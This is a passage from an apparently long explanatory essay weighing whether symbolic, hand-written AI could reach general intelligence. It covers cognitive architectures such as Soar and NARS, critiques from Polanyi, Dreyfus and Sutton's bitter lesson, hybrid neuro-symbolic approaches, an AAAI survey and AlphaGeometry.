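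An obvious remedy is a default rule that everything stays the same unless something changes it. Ordinary logic can't express this, because in it a new fact never cancels an old conclusion. In 1980 McCarthy published circumscription, a logic that can express it, in which the program assumes as few exceptions as possible. Steve Hanks and Drew McDermott then found a simple story in which the obvious way of using it failed. Someone loads a gun, waits, and fires it at Fred. Fred should die, which is an exception to the default that living people stay alive. But the logic equally allowed the gun to become unloaded during the wait, in which case Fred survives. Each version contains one exception, so assuming as few as possible doesn't rule out the one where Fred survives.

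Logicians have since found methods that handle this story and many like it. The remaining difficulty is supplying the facts, which Lenat's Cyc project set out to do. McCarthy never promised quick results. He later wrote that most AI researchers thought human-level AI needed fundamental new ideas, so nobody could predict when it would arrive.

### Soar, and one decision from start to finish

A cognitive architecture is meant to limit what people must write by hand to a small, fixed set of memories and processes that is the same for every task. The system acquires the rest through instruction and practice. This is probably the most promising version of the case for symbolic AI, and Soar is its most developed example. Newell, John Laird and Paul Rosenbloom began it in the early 1980s, and Laird still works on it.

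Suppose a robot running Soar has to build a tower of blocks. *Introduction to the Soar Cognitive Architecture* (Laird, 2022) uses a simpler version of this example. The robot's working memory holds what it currently sees, its goals and its intermediate conclusions. A long-term memory holds if-then rules, called production rules. The decision begins when the vision system detects three blocks, each sitting on another block, and Soar adds this to working memory.

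All the rules that match the situation then fire at once. One rule proposes moving any clear, stacked block to the table, so it fires three times and produces three proposals. Another rejects the removal of a block that already belongs to the tower, which eliminates one proposal. Soar's fixed decision procedure now has two possible moves and no basis for choosing between them, which Laird calls an impasse.

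Many programs would stop or choose at random. Soar opens a substate, a separate workspace where it treats the choice between the two moves as a new problem. It uses the same cycle of proposing and selecting to simulate the result of each move, finds that one brings the tower closer to completion, and records a preference for it. This preference resolves the impasse, so Soar selects the move. Other rules then turn the move into a motor command, which the output phase sends to the arm.

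Soar also learns from the episode by a process called chunking. It traces back through its reasoning to find which facts about the blocks led to the new preference. Those facts become the conditions of a new rule, and the preference becomes its action. When the same facts hold again, the rule fires immediately and Soar avoids the impasse.

An impasse also occurs if no rule proposes an action, or if Soar has chosen an action but has no rules for performing it. In the second case, Soar breaks the action into parts. For example, "move block" becomes "pick up" and "put down", and each of these becomes movements of the arm and gripper. So planning, problem solving and the division of tasks all come from one mechanism, whereas GPS needed a person to describe each new kind of problem in advance.

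Researchers have used Soar in more than 20 real robots. Some Soar agents have run for 30 days without interruption, and Soar has responded in real time with tens of millions of items in its memories. The best demonstration of its generality is Rosie, an agent that learns new games and household tasks from a human instructor in simple English. *Acquiring Grounded Representations of Words with Situated Interactive Instruction*, older work posted online in 2025, describes a similar agent that learns words this way. When an instructor uses an unfamiliar verb and explains how to carry it out, chunking turns the explanation into rules for performing the action.

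Laird also graded Soar on 15 abilities that he considers important for human-like agents. He gave it "yes" on eight, "partial" on five and "no" on two (a sense of self and common-sense knowledge). Newell had graded Soar on nine of the 15 in 1990, 32 years earlier. Language and life in a social community rose from "no" to "partial". Learning fell from "yes" to "partial" because Laird applied a stricter standard. The other six grades stayed the same.

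Laird, Soar's builder, assigned these grades himself, and they mostly record whether any Soar agent has shown an ability. He concedes that a harsher judge would change many of his "yes" grades to "partial", and that after 40 years essential elements still seem to be missing. He also says that agents don't learn new tasks from scratch without the knowledge that people built into Rosie. The hand-written core is therefore not as small as the argument for architectures requires.

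### ACT-R

The psychologist John Anderson developed ACT-R at Carnegie Mellon University. It resembles Soar, but its main aim is to model human behaviour, including its limits, as Laird (2022) explains in *An Analysis and Comparison of ACT-R and Soar*. ACT-R's working memory consists of a few small buffers, such as one for the current goal and one for the latest fact recalled from memory. In each cycle, which represents about 50 milliseconds of human thought, it selects a single rule that matches the buffers. If several match, it favours the one with the highest utility, a number that rises or falls with the rewards that follow the rule's use.

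Facts compete in a similar way. ACT-R gives each fact an activation

$$B = \ln \sum_j t_j^{-0.5}$$

where each $t_j$ is the time in seconds since one past use of the fact. In the simplest version of the model, recall takes $e^{-B}$ seconds. A fact used once, 4 seconds ago, takes 2 seconds to recall. If the person had also used it 100 seconds ago, recall would take 1.67 seconds. With equations like this ACT-R can predict how quickly people answer and what they forget.

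The best practical result of Anderson's theory, ACT-R, is Cognitive Tutor, an algebra-teaching program that compares a pupil's steps with a rule-based model of how pupils solve problems. In a large trial by the RAND Corporation, it made no measurable difference in the first year, but in the second it raised high-school pupils' scores by about 0.2 standard deviations, a useful gain for a school programme. This supports ACT-R as a theory of how people learn algebra, but it is weak evidence about superintelligence, because a faithful model of human limits is an odd starting point for a system that should far exceed them.

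### NARS and OpenCog Hyperon

Pei Wang of Temple University designed NARS, the Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System, around his definition of intelligence as the ability to adapt with insufficient knowledge and resources. A NARS program treats everything it has learned about the world as uncertain, and it does not depend on having time to consider everything relevant.

Every belief in NARS has two numbers. If $w$ is the amount of evidence and $w^+$ the part in favour, then

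$$f = \frac{w^+}{w}, \qquad c = \frac{w}{w+1}$$

where $f$ is the belief's frequency and $c$ is the confidence, which approaches 1 as evidence accumulates. Suppose NARS believes that Tweety is a bird ($f = 1$, $c = 0.9$) and that birds fly ($f = 0.9$, $c = 0.9$). Its rule for deduction multiplies the two frequencies to get the new frequency, and all four numbers to get the new confidence. It concludes that Tweety flies with $f = 0.9$ and $c = 0.73$. It then receives strong evidence that Tweety does not fly ($f = 0$, $c = 0.9$). NARS converts both confidences back into amounts of evidence and adds them up, and the belief that Tweety flies drops to $f = 0.21$ with $c = 0.92$. Nobody had to write an exception for penguins.

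At each step, NARS picks a task and a related belief at random, favouring those with high priority, and draws whatever conclusion they allow. It discards low-priority items when memory fills up. These methods keep it from searching endlessly, but it may miss a conclusion even when it has all the facts needed to reach it. Its demonstrations are small. Versions of NARS have learned simple video games such as Pong and have reasoned about traffic in street video, where a neural network first identified the cars and people.

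OpenCog Hyperon is the most ambitious of these projects. Ben Goertzel, who popularised the term "artificial general intelligence", leads it with funding from SingularityNET, an organisation he founded. Hyperon stores facts, rules, goals and programs in one large network of symbols called the Atomspace. Programs in its language, MeTTa, find patterns in this network and replace or add to them. The programs are also part of the network, so they can modify each other. Goertzel plans to have logical reasoning, evolving programs and neural networks all work on the Atomspace, so that when one method stops making progress, the others can contribute results it can use.

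This "cognitive synergy" is still a hypothesis. Earlier versions of OpenCog controlled virtual pets and supplied some of the dialogue for the humanoid robot Sophia, but neither task required general ability. The developers released an early version of Hyperon in 2024.

Goertzel is also the only builder here with a well-known timeline for human-level AI. He said in 2024 that it could plausibly arrive in three to eight years (2027 to 2032), and that superhuman AI might follow within a few years. In 2006 he had argued that a determined effort could reach the singularity, a runaway growth of machine intelligence, in ten years. The newer forecast comes from someone who raises money for the project, and no published Hyperon result shows a path from its present abilities to human level. Soar's developers say on its website that they intend it to support every capability of a general intelligent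 agent, but they set no date.

### How much of this avoids learning

| | What it learns while running | Neural components |
|---|---|---|
| Soar | New rules, the value of actions, a record of its experiences | None in the core, but some projects attach language models |
| ACT-R | Combined rules, the usefulness of rules, the activation of facts | None in the core, but one project links it to a language model |
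| NARS | Beliefs and the evidence for them | None in the core, but developers have added vision networks |
| Hyperon | Beliefs, programs and neural network weights | Part of the plan |

All four systems learn. Soar, ACT-R and NARS fit only the looser reading of the question, and Hyperon is a hybrid by design. The builders of the leading architectures evidently concluded that a mind needs to learn, but they disagree with the mainstream about what should do the learning.

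Recent work on Soar is also moving toward hybrids. In *CogRec* (2025), a product recommendation system, Soar queries a large language model when it reaches an impasse, and chunking stores the answer as a permanent rule. *NL2GenSym* (2025) uses language models to write Soar's rules from descriptions in ordinary English. Its worked example is the water jug puzzle, which involves measuring out an amount of water with jugs of other sizes. The best solution takes Soar five decision cycles. Both projects use a neural network to supply the missing knowledge that Laird identified, so they are evidence for Soar as a component of a hybrid system, not for Soar alone.

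*From Cognitive Architectures to Language Agents* (Fan and Lan, 2026) compares ten older architectures with recent programs built around language models. It finds that the newer programs already have substantial versions of adaptive memory, recovery from failure and learned skills, which their developers often arrived at independently. The designers of the older architectures may therefore have been right about what a mind needs. Fan and Lan found no recent program with the whole of Soar's sequence, in which a specific kind of impasse opens an isolated workspace and the solution becomes a rule. But they do not claim that the old mechanisms improve performance, and if the mechanisms do help, developers can add them to systems that already have the broad knowledge Soar lacks.

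### The claimed advantages of symbolic design

Supporters say that people can read a symbolic system's reasoning. Soar's rules show which facts led to which action, and a designer can write a rule that makes a robot avoid collisions before it has learned anything. This is an advantage for safety, but it weakens as systems grow, because nobody can read ten million rules and foresee how they will interact. The learned numbers that influence Soar's and ACT-R's choices are also less informative than the rules. A person can see that one action has a higher value than another but must reconstruct the history of rewards to find out why.

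Another advantage of symbolic systems is that they can reason exactly. A correct deduction from true premises can't be wrong, however long it is, and Soar's latest version of chunking ensures that a new rule is correct relative to the reasoning that produced it. The rule can still be wrong if the reasoning started from false facts or assumptions. If the robot's model of how blocks balance is mistaken, chunking turns the mistake into a rule that fires instantly. Laird adds that chunking does not work on decisions that depend on numerical preferences, so Soar lacks this exactness in the uncertain situations where it relies on those preferences.

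Symbolic systems can also learn from very little data. Soar needs to learn a rule only once, and Rosie can pick up a task from a single lesson. ACT-R has to rediscover a combined rule several times before using it, to imitate people's need for practice. A neural network trained from scratch usually needs far more examples. But Rosie starts the lesson with hand-written knowledge of grammar, objects and actions, and a fair comparison would count the years of work that went into that knowledge. A trained language model can also learn a new task from one explanation.

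The last claim is that symbolic AI needs little energy. MYCIN and XCON ran on computers much weaker than a modern phone, and Soar can make a decision within 50 milliseconds even with millions of items in long-term memory. For the tasks these systems can do, they surely use less energy than a large language model. But nobody has a symbolic system with general ability, so nobody can measure how much energy one would use. There are reasons to expect energy use to rise steeply as these systems become more general. Laird reports that matching rules takes significantly more computation as working memory grows, which is why Soar keeps most of its knowledge elsewhere and retrieves it piece by piece. Soar's developers acknowledge that using all available knowledge for every task becomes unattainable as the knowledge grows and the tasks become more varied.

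## The case against: unwritten knowledge, exploding searches and the advantage of learning

Newell and Simon's hypothesis implies only that a suitable program exists, and critics doubt that people could write it. They argue that experts cannot state much of what they know, that searches grow exponentially, and that a logical description of a changing world seems to need endless statements. They also point out that methods that exploit computing power have repeatedly beaten methods built on human knowledge. A few of these claims, if true, would make a hand-written general intelligence impossible. The rest would only make it expensive and slow to build, but the delay could still push it past a mid-2030s deadline.

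### Knowledge that nobody can state

Michael Polanyi (1962), a chemist who became a philosopher, observed in *Tacit Knowing* that people know things they cannot tell. A cyclist knows how to stay upright but usually can't explain how, and may even believe a wrong explanation. Polanyi called this tacit knowledge and found it in intellectual work too. Medical students, for example, can read about symptoms in a textbook, but they have to learn to recognise them at the bedside. His best-known wording, "we can know more than we can tell", comes from a later book, *The Tacit Dimension*.

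Faces were one of Polanyi's main examples. Almost any description of a friend's face also fits millions of strangers, but you can pick the friend out at a glance. The British police of the time had a file of 550 slides showing different features, such as eyes, lips and chins. A witness chose the closest matches, and the police combined them into a picture. If the slides covered five parts of the face equally, they could make $110^5$ faces, or about 16 billion, which is more than the number of people alive. Even so, Polanyi reported that the picture was only one clue among others. Even a photograph is sometimes not enough. Klaus Fuchs, the physicist who passed atomic secrets to the Soviet Union, hesitated over pictures of his suspected accomplice and recognised him only from a film of him walking.

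The argument against hand-written AI has three premises: general intelligence includes skills like these, programmers can write down only rules that somebody can state, and nobody can state the rules behind these skills.

Even a cup is hard to define by hand. "A small open container with a handle" excludes paper cups and Japanese teacups but includes saucepans. You could add exceptions, but the program also needs a definition of "handle" in terms of the millions of brightness and colour values a camera delivers, which is harder to write. That definition has to work from every angle, in any light, and when a hand covers half the cup. Toddlers recognise cups easily, but nobody has managed to write down how they do it.

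The roboticist Hans Moravec noticed in the 1980s that this is part of a pattern, now called Moravec's paradox. It was fairly easy to make computers play checkers or do well on intelligence tests, but very hard to give them the perception and movement of a one-year-old. He argued that evolution spent hundreds of millions of years refining sight and movement, which now work without our being aware of the steps. Abstract reasoning is recent and slow, and we notice ourselves doing it, so we can describe it to a programmer. The early history of AI fits this well, since the Logic Theorist was proving theorems in 1956, more than a decade before Shakey struggled with a straight corridor.

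The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus thought that even chess depends on tacit knowledge. In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, Dreyfus (1965) examined a player's spoken account of choosing a move. The player notices that a rook is undefended and then works through the possible moves one at a time, as a search program does. Simon explained the noticing as an unconscious search. Dreyfus asked why, in that case, the player would switch from a fast unconscious search to a slow conscious one. He concluded that noticing is a different process, in which cues from all over the board stay at the edge of awareness and make one area look interesting.

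Dreyfus then went much further and claimed that digital computers could never do this, because they handle only discrete, unambiguous data, and that progress would have to wait for "computers of an entirely different sort". He was wrong. Neural networks run on ordinary digital computers and recognise faces very well. In the lecture notes *Alchemy and AI*, Wollowski (2024) revisited the four areas where Dreyfus saw stagnation and judged that neural networks now outperform humans in games, translation and pattern recognition, but not in problem solving. That judgement is generous on translation and probably out of date on problem solving, since language models reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025.

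However, the systems that refuted Dreyfus learned their skills from examples. His weaker claim, that people can't write these skills down as rules, has held up much better.

Polanyi's account of teaching suggests why learning helps. He argued that a teacher's instructions always leave a gap, which the pupil fills by an intelligent effort, discovering something that the teacher could not put into words. A program that learns from labelled photographs fills the gap in a similar way, because people can label the photographs that show cups without knowing how they recognise a cup.

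The best reply to these arguments is that a designer doesn't have to copy human skill. Dreyfus himself records that a program by the logician Hao Wang, which used no human-style rules of thumb, took under five minutes to prove all 52 theorems in the Logic Theorist's test, including the 14 that had defeated it. In 2005 the Japanese company Murata showed a robot that balanced on a bicycle using a heavy spinning disc, which human cyclists don't do. Polanyi also accepted that research might uncover how a skill works, so a physicist can explain what a cyclist knows only tacitly.

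Programmers may still be able to write a skill by hand when the knowledge behind it is tacit, but somebody has to discover a method instead of asking an expert for one. How long that takes depends on the skill. Balance follows from a few equations, but as far as anyone knows, there is no comparably short theory of what makes something look like a cup, even though researchers spent decades looking for one.

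### Searches that grow too fast

Search looks like a way around missing knowledge, because a program can try possibilities until one of them works. The trouble is the combinatorial explosion. If there are $b$ options at each step and a solution takes $d$ steps, the number of possible sequences is

$$b^d$$

With 10 options at each of 20 steps, there are $10^{20}$ possible sequences. A computer that checked a billion sequences per second would need about 3,200 years to try them all. A computer a thousand times faster would finish in a little over three years, but would need about 3,200 years for a problem three steps longer. At 40 steps, the original computer would need more than 20 trillion times the age of the universe.

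Real problems often have very large search spaces. Scientific American's *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?* (2025) puts the number of positions in the game of Go at about $10^{170}$. Go has a fixed list of legal moves, but a person planning a career or a research project has to think of the options first.

The standard reply is that good heuristics (rules of thumb for which options to consider) prune the tree. If a heuristic discards eight of the ten options at every step, only $2^{20}$ sequences remain, about a million, and the computer checks them in a thousandth of a second.

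This works only if the heuristic almost never discards the right option. Suppose just one sequence solves the problem and the heuristic has a 5% chance of rejecting the correct option at each step. The chance that the solution survives all 20 steps is $0.95^{20}$, or 36%. With an error rate of 1%, it is 82%. Long problems therefore need extremely reliable heuristics, which often have to come from experts who can't explain what they know.

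Dreyfus found an example of this in Newell's early plans for a chess program. Considering a queen sacrifice is usually a waste of time, but occasionally the sacrifice wins the game. Newell suggested that the program should consider such sacrifices now and then, at random. Dreyfus objected that it should consider them in positions where they were relevant, and no known heuristic could identify those positions. Every heuristic of the time either discarded some good moves or risked exponential growth in the number of moves to search.

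Some pruning doesn't reduce accuracy, though. In a two-player game, once a program has found one crushing reply to a move, it can reject the move without examining the other replies. This is the idea behind alpha-beta pruning. If the program happens to look at the best moves first, the search shrinks from $b^d$ to roughly $b^{d/2}$, which shortens it from 3,200 years to ten seconds. Dreyfus accepted that the explosion was only a practical objection in a finite game like chess, and better pruning and faster hardware eventually overcame it.

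Programs can also work out some heuristics themselves. A route planner can estimate the remaining distance by ignoring the roads and measuring a straight line. Modern planning programs similarly take an arbitrary problem, drop some of its restrictions, solve the easier version and use the length of that solution as an estimate. I think this is the strongest answer for a researcher who wants to avoid learning altogether, because nobody has to write hints for each new problem. But a person still has to describe the problem formally, including every action, its conditions and its effects.

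Learning is the other source of heuristics. DeepMind trained a neural network to predict the most promising moves in Go, so AlphaGo had to search only a tiny part of the tree. *Don't Forget Imagination!* (Vityaev and Mantsivoda, 2025) argues that experience plays the same role for human mathematicians, who find proofs largely by intuition and use logic to write them up and check them. On this view, symbolic AI researchers mistook the way mathematicians check proofs for the way they think. This is a position paper that promotes Vityaev and Mantsivoda's own learning method, but its account fits Dreyfus's chess player, who noticed the rook before calculating anything.

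A search through finitely many possibilities always ends eventually, so the explosion is a problem of how much computation and time the search needs. Every kind of AI faces this problem, but learned systems cope better because training gives them heuristics that nobody had to put into words.

### Stating what stays the same

The frame problem, the need to state everything that an action leaves unchanged, gets worse as a system grows.

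A household robot might have 100 facts to keep track of (the door is open, the lamp is on) and 50 possible actions, which makes 5,000 action-fact pairs. If each action changes two facts, 100 of the pairs involve a change. The other 4,900 each need a statement that the action leaves the fact unchanged, such as "if the lamp is on and the robot opens the door, the lamp is still on". Each new action requires 98 more of these statements.

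In 1991 the logician Raymond Reiter, building on earlier proposals, published a neat solution. He wrote one "successor-state axiom" for each fact, covering everything that can make it true or false:

$$F(do(a,s)) \leftrightarrow \gamma_F^+(a,s) \lor \big(F(s) \land \neg\gamma_F^-(a,s)\big)$$

Here $do(a,s)$ is the situation that results from doing action $a$ in situation $s$. The symbol $\gamma_F^+$ stands for the conditions under which the action makes $F$ true, and $\gamma_F^-$ for those under which it makes $F$ false. In words, the door is open after an action if the action opened it, or if it was open before and the action did not close it. The axiom doesn't mention the lamp, so switching on the lamp leaves the door as it was.

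The robot now needs 100 of these axioms instead of 5,000 statements. It needs another 50 to specify when each action is possible, and a declaration that the actions are all different. Adding an action that changes two facts means revising two axioms. A program can produce the axioms from an ordinary list of what each action changes.

This more or less solves the part of the frame problem that concerns the number of statements needed. But Reiter's method assumes that the list of causes is complete, and outside a formal puzzle it never is. For example, a draught can shut the door, a chair on the other side can stop it from opening, and carrying a tray also moves the cups on it, except any that fall off.

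The remaining problem is deciding what is relevant. Dreyfus used the example of betting on a horse. A bettor normally looks at the horse's age, jockey and past results, but occasionally the race depends on something else, such as an allergy to goldenrod or a fight between the jockey and the owner. A machine that checks every fact that might matter will never finish. If it ignores the unusual ones, it will sometimes do worse than an intelligent person. Sampling the unusual facts at random doesn't help, because nobody can write a list of them to sample from.

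The philosopher Daniel Dennett made the same point in 1984 with a story about a robot that must rescue its spare battery from a room with a time bomb. The bomb goes off while one version of the robot is still working out that removing the battery won't change the colour of the walls. Its designers teach the next version to separate relevant consequences from irrelevant ones, and it sits outside the room listing thousands of consequences to ignore. Reiter's axioms would not have helped either version, because they let a program deduce the consequences of an action correctly but don't pick out the few worth considering.

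A defender of symbolic AI can answer that people don't meet Dreyfus's standard either. Most bettors know nothing about the horse's allergies, and Dreyfus admitted that a machine with only the ordinary facts might beat the average tipster. A reasonable guess about relevance is enough, and NARS and Soar already ration their attention. In NARS, the priorities that direct attention change with experience. Purely hand-written rules for relevance have worked inside a single field, as in XCON, whose designers knew what mattered when configuring a computer. Such rules can fail when something outside the field matters, as in MYCIN's cholera case.

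Dreyfus presented judging relevance as something digital computers can't do. Language models are a counterexample, since they usually pick out what matters in a question without being given a list. Hand-written rules haven't come close to doing this across all areas of life, although nobody has proved that they can't.

### Connecting symbols to things

The psychologist Stevan Harnad raised a related difficulty in 1990, the symbol grounding problem. Someone trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary written only in Chinese would find each entry explained in more characters they couldn't read. Similarly, if a program links its symbol for "cup" only to other symbols, such as "drink" and "liquid", only the human reader connects the symbol to actual cups.

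A camera and an arm could connect the machine's symbols to real objects, a link that Newell and Simon's definition of a symbol system already requires. But the machine would then have to recognise cups, and nobody can write the rule for that. Harnad suggested that neural networks could learn the connection, which would make the system a hybrid.

Some philosophers think a machine can't understand anything unless its symbols are grounded, meaning connected to the things they represent. Bostrom defines superintelligence by performance, so grounding matters here mainly because it is more work for a system's builders. Pure mathematics requires little of this work because its objects can't be observed with a camera.

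### The bitter lesson

In *The Bitter Lesson*, Richard Sutton (2019), one of the founders of reinforcement learning, described a pattern that he thinks has repeated over 70 years of AI research. Researchers build their own understanding of a problem into a program. This helps in the short term and is satisfying to do, but progress levels off. The breakthrough eventually comes from the opposite approach, which relies on more computation.

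His explanation is that the price of computation keeps falling exponentially, while researchers plan as if they will always have the computer they have now. If the computation a dollar buys doubles every two years, a method that can use all of it has 32 times as much to work with after ten years and about 1,000 times as much after twenty. A set of hand-written rules grows only as fast as people can write and maintain it.

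Speech recognition is one of Sutton's examples. In a competition DARPA sponsored in the 1970s, many entrants used knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract. Others used hidden Markov models, which treat speech as a chain of unseen units, each with probabilities for the sounds it produces and for the unit that comes next. Training estimates these probabilities from recordings, and the program then looks for the words that best explain the sounds in a new recording. Sutton writes that the statistical methods won, and that deep learning later went further in the same direction, with less human knowledge and more data.

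The history is a little more complicated than Sutton's account. Harpy, the program that met DARPA's targets in 1976, searched a large network that its developers had compiled from a hand-written grammar and pronunciations. The field still moved in the direction Sutton describes, with statistical methods taking over in the following decade.

In computer vision, researchers tried to define objects by their edges, or as "generalized cylinders", shapes made by sweeping an outline along a line. A cup would be a short, wide cylinder with a thin, bent one for the handle. Later they designed methods such as SIFT, which describes small patches of an image in a way that changes little when the image is resized or rotated. The 2012 ImageNet competition tested programs on photographs of 1,000 kinds of object, and counted an error when the right answer wasn't among a program's top five guesses. A neural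 network that learned its own features had an error rate of 15.3%. The runner-up, which combined hand-designed features with a learned classifier, had an error rate of 26.2%.

The first layer of such a network usually learns to detect edges, so the earlier researchers were right that edges matter. But they could not supply the thousands of less obvious features that later layers detect.

Translation also fits the pattern, although Sutton mentions only language processing in general. The philosopher Yehoshua Bar-Hillel pointed out in 1960 that a computer would struggle with "the box was in the pen", where "pen" means a child's playpen, because understanding it requires knowing the usual sizes of boxes and pens. Dreyfus added that each word's meaning depends on the words around it, whose meanings depend on context too, so a program that has to settle each word before the others goes round in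 a circle. Around 1990, IBM researchers avoided writing such knowledge down by collecting statistics from Canadian parliamentary proceedings, which exist in English and French. Google replaced rule-based translation with a statistical system in the 2000s, then replaced that with a neural network in 2016.

### What the lesson leaves open

Sutton's "The Bitter Lesson" names two methods that keep improving with more computation, search and learning, although people often cite it as an argument for machine learning. In his chess example, the program that beat Kasparov in 1997 won by massive search, with little learning. Scientific American misreads the essay when it describes the chess case as a victory for programs "fed lots of game data".

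The lesson therefore counts against hand-coded knowledge, but not against every method that avoids learning. A researcher could accept all of Sutton's account of AI's history and still write a short, general search program to run on an enormous computer.

A search program that doesn't learn would need its designers to supply a way to work out what each action leads to and a test for success. In chess, both fit on a page. In mathematics, a proof checker provides the test. For medicine or running a business, someone would have to write a model of how patients or customers behave, and people have trouble writing down that kind of knowledge. If the program worked out the model from observations instead, it would be learning. Search without learning is most promising where people can state the rules exactly, which they can't do for most of what a superintelligence would have to do.

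The historical argument also has limits. Sutton's cases come from games, perception and language, not from payroll software or railway signalling, which still rely on hand-written rules. In *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs*, Rogers (2026) distinguishes a "hard" reading, that scale is all you need, from a "soft" one, that approaches relying on human knowledge have historically lost to those relying on computation. The history supports the soft reading but can't establish the hard one, because researchers kept inventing better learning methods while their computers were getting faster.

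The roboticist Rodney Brooks made a similar objection in *A Better Lesson*, within days of Sutton's essay. He argued that learning systems still depend on human ingenuity, but in different places. The image networks that Sutton praised work because people designed them to recognise an object wherever it appears in the picture. People also choose the network's structure and collect and label the training images. Brooks cited a network that mistook a stop sign with some tape on it for a 45 mph speed limit sign. No human driver would do this, because people know that stop signs are red. He argued that teaching a network this with a huge set of labelled images would build in human knowledge just as much as programming a stage that handles colour.

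He also objected to the resources that learning requires. Networks can need enormous numbers of examples where a person needs a handful, and only very large companies can afford to train the biggest ones. A self-driving car's computers used about 2,500 watts, compared with 20 for a human brain, and chips were no longer improving as quickly as before. His own lesson was that researchers should count all the resources a solution uses, including human work.

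Brooks is right that learning systems contain a lot of human design, but this supports hand-written AI less than it might seem. Someone had to invent the network structure that finds objects anywhere in a picture, but the same structure works for cups, faces and X-rays, while a written definition of a cup works only for cups. Labelling is also easier than writing rules, since anyone can say that a photograph shows a cup. His warning about cost still has force as an argument about efficiency, but it has held up less well as a forecast, because companies kept increasing their spending on computation and their systems kept improving.

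Sutton said in 2025, in remarks that Scientific American reprinted, that the lesson still applies and that adding "a symbolic, more manually crafted element is probably a mistake". The Tech's *Richard Sutton talks vision for superintelligence in Dertouzos Lecture on May 13* (2026) reports that he repeated at MIT that built-in knowledge eventually holds back progress, and gave the example of vision programs with hand-written edge detection.

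He is also a prominent critic of large language models, which he calls a dead end for superintelligence, but that doesn't make him an ally of symbolic AI. He complains that these models depend too much on human knowledge absorbed from text and too little on their own experience. His proposed alternative, OaK, would start with nothing specific to the world and learn everything while running. He thinks its core might fit into five pages of code. He admitted that he can't show large-scale examples yet, because neural networks still tend to forget old things when they learn new ones.

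In *Richard Sutton*, an interview from September 2025, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Sutton whether the lesson would still hold once there were AI researchers whose numbers grew with computing power. The lesson depends on human effort being scarce, so such researchers might make hand-crafted solutions worthwhile again. Sutton replied that the lesson was an observation about 70 years of history and need not hold for the next 70. But he doubted that the scenario made sense as a route to general intelligence, because it requires someone to have built it already.

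## The case for combining symbols with neural networks

Many researchers accept much of the criticism of both traditions and want to combine them. The best-known advocate of this approach is Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has argued for hybrids since his 2001 book *The Algebraic Mind*. He made his case to general readers in his 2022 Nautilus article *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*.

Marcus thinks that neural networks and symbols are good at different things. A network can find a rabbit photo among thousands because it resembles other rabbit photos, and an occasional mistake does no harm. Networks are less reliable on cases unlike their training data. For example, a Tesla in self-driving mode recognised neither a person standing in the middle of the road nor the stop sign they were holding up, so the driver had to take over. Symbolic operations don't depend on resemblance, so a word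 processor can copy any paragraph, however unusual. But Marcus concedes that purely symbolic programs have done badly at recognising images and speech.

Spell-checking is his example of a task that benefits from both. Programmers used to write rules for common errors, such as swapping two letters. Google could instead consult its logs, which show people typing "teh book" and then "the book". But Google also corrected "cleopxjqco" to "Cleopatra", and the logs were no help there because probably nobody had typed "cleopxjqco" before.

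Marcus gives four reasons for hybrids: much human knowledge exists mainly in symbolic form, neural networks struggle even with arithmetic, symbols are better for exact calculation and formal proofs of correctness, and people can't see why a network made a decision. The first two have weakened since 2022. Language models learn recipes and history from ordinary text without anyone turning them into rules, and newer models are far better at arithmetic than GPT-3, the model he criticised. However, newer models often run a short program when a task requires an exact answer, which supports his third reason.

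Marcus also cites a 2021 contest in NetHack, a game that generates a new dungeon each time it is played. A purely symbolic program beat the best neural entries by a score of three to one. NetHack displays its dungeon as text characters, so the program didn't have to recognise images.

Belle and Marcus make a more academic version of the case in *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*. They argue that AI needs more than scale and point out that large models still have trouble with reliable symbolic reasoning.

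### The AAAI survey

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025) surveyed researchers for a report on the future of the field and received 475 responses. About 67% of respondents worked mainly in universities and 19% in corporate research. Just over half (53%) were in North America, and about a fifth were students.

When asked for the minimum percentage of symbolic AI techniques needed to reach human-level reasoning, 61.8% of those who answered said at least 50%, including 24.8% who said 75% or more. The other 38.2% said 25% or less.

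Only slightly over 55% of respondents, or a little over 260 people, chose to answer the questions on reasoning. About 160 people therefore answered 50% or more, a third of everyone who took the survey. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* reported this as the view of over 60% of researchers.

The meaning of "50% symbolic" is also unclear. The percentage could refer to lines of code, computing time or the number of components, and these can differ widely for the same system. Only 23.7% of respondents thought that a process must use a formal system and solver to count as reasoning, so many of those who want a large symbolic share may have in mind something looser than the expert systems of the 1980s.

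According to The Decoder, 76% of respondents thought that scaling up current AI approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce artificial general intelligence (AGI). RTInsights' *New Survey Shows Cautious Optimism for AGI* (2025) reports that 84% think neural networks alone are insufficient for AGI.

None of these figures measures support for symbolic AI alone. Someone who thinks neural networks will not suffice may believe that AI also needs symbolic techniques, a better learning method, or something nobody has invented yet. A minimum of 50% symbolic techniques still allows up to 50% of other techniques. AAAI published the results in March 2025, four months before general language models reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), so some respondents might answer differently now.

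### How AlphaGeometry works

AlphaGeometry, which Google DeepMind published in January 2024, writes proofs for geometry problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the leading mathematics contest for school pupils. Other researchers have since tested its parts separately, which shows how much each one contributes.

The symbolic part is a deduction engine. It applies hand-written if-then rules to the facts in the problem until no rule produces anything new.

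The engine also converts facts about angles, lengths and ratios into linear equations. Let $d_1$ to $d_4$ be the directions of four lines. If the angle between lines 1 and 2 equals the angle between lines 3 and 4, then

$$d_1 - d_2 = d_3 - d_4$$

If lines 2 and 4 are also known to be parallel, then $d_2 = d_4$. It follows that $d_1 = d_3$, so lines 1 and 3 are parallel too. The engine solves large sets of such equations at once and passes the new facts back to its rules.

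Many olympiad problems can't be solved this way because the proof requires a point that isn't in the original diagram. DeepMind illustrated this with a triangle in which the sides $AB$ and $AC$ are equal. The task is to prove that the angles at $B$ and $C$ are equal. Suppose the engine has no rule for this and gets stuck. The neural part, a small language model, then proposes a new point $D$, the midpoint of $BC$. The engine now has two triangles, $ABD$ and $ACD$, which share the side $AD$. The sides $BD$ and $CD$ are equal because $D$ is the midpoint, and $AB$ and $AC$ are equal by assumption. If the three sides of one triangle equal the three sides of another, their corresponding angles are equal too, so the angles at $B$ and $C$ are equal. On harder problems the model and the engine take turns until they find a proof or run out of time.

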